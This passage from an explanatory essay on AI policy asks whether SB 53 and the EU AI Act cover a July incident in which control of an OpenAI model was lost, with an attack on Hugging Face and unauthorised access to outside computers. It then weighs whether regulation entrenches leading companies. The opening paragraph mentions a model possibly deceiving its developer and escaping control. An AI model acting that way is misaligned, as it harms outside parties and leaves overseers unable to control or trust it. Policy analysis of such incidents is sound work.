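Neither law clearly covers what happened in July. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. The attack could also count if a model deceived its own developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, but lawyers could argue for years about whether that happened. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the main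 model involved, but it released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, while other copies of Sol were on the agents' message board. Lawmakers could close these gaps by requiring companies to report any unauthorised access to outside computers, whether or not the model is for sale or anyone gets hurt.

### Whether regulation protects the leading companies

Critics say binding rules entrench the leading companies. Many of the costs are fixed, including lawyers, auditors and record-keeping. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue. Established companies may therefore support regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more.

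European privacy law provides some evidence for this. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared websites' use of outside technology suppliers before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Websites soon cut their use of these suppliers by about 15%, and the market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining market share relative to its smaller competitors.

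Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting smaller companies. Under SB 53, the start-up earning $100 million would escape most of the duties even if it trained a very large model. The exemption protects competition, but a small company with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large one. A better threshold might depend on what the model can do, and a public fund could pay for testing that a small developer could not afford.

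Self-regulation can also entrench the leading companies. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They may choose standards that suit their own products and make their competitors' products look unsafe. Smaller developers can lobby a legislature or challenge a regulator's decision in court, but they have no comparable right to influence standards that their largest competitors write. They could still bring an antitrust suit.
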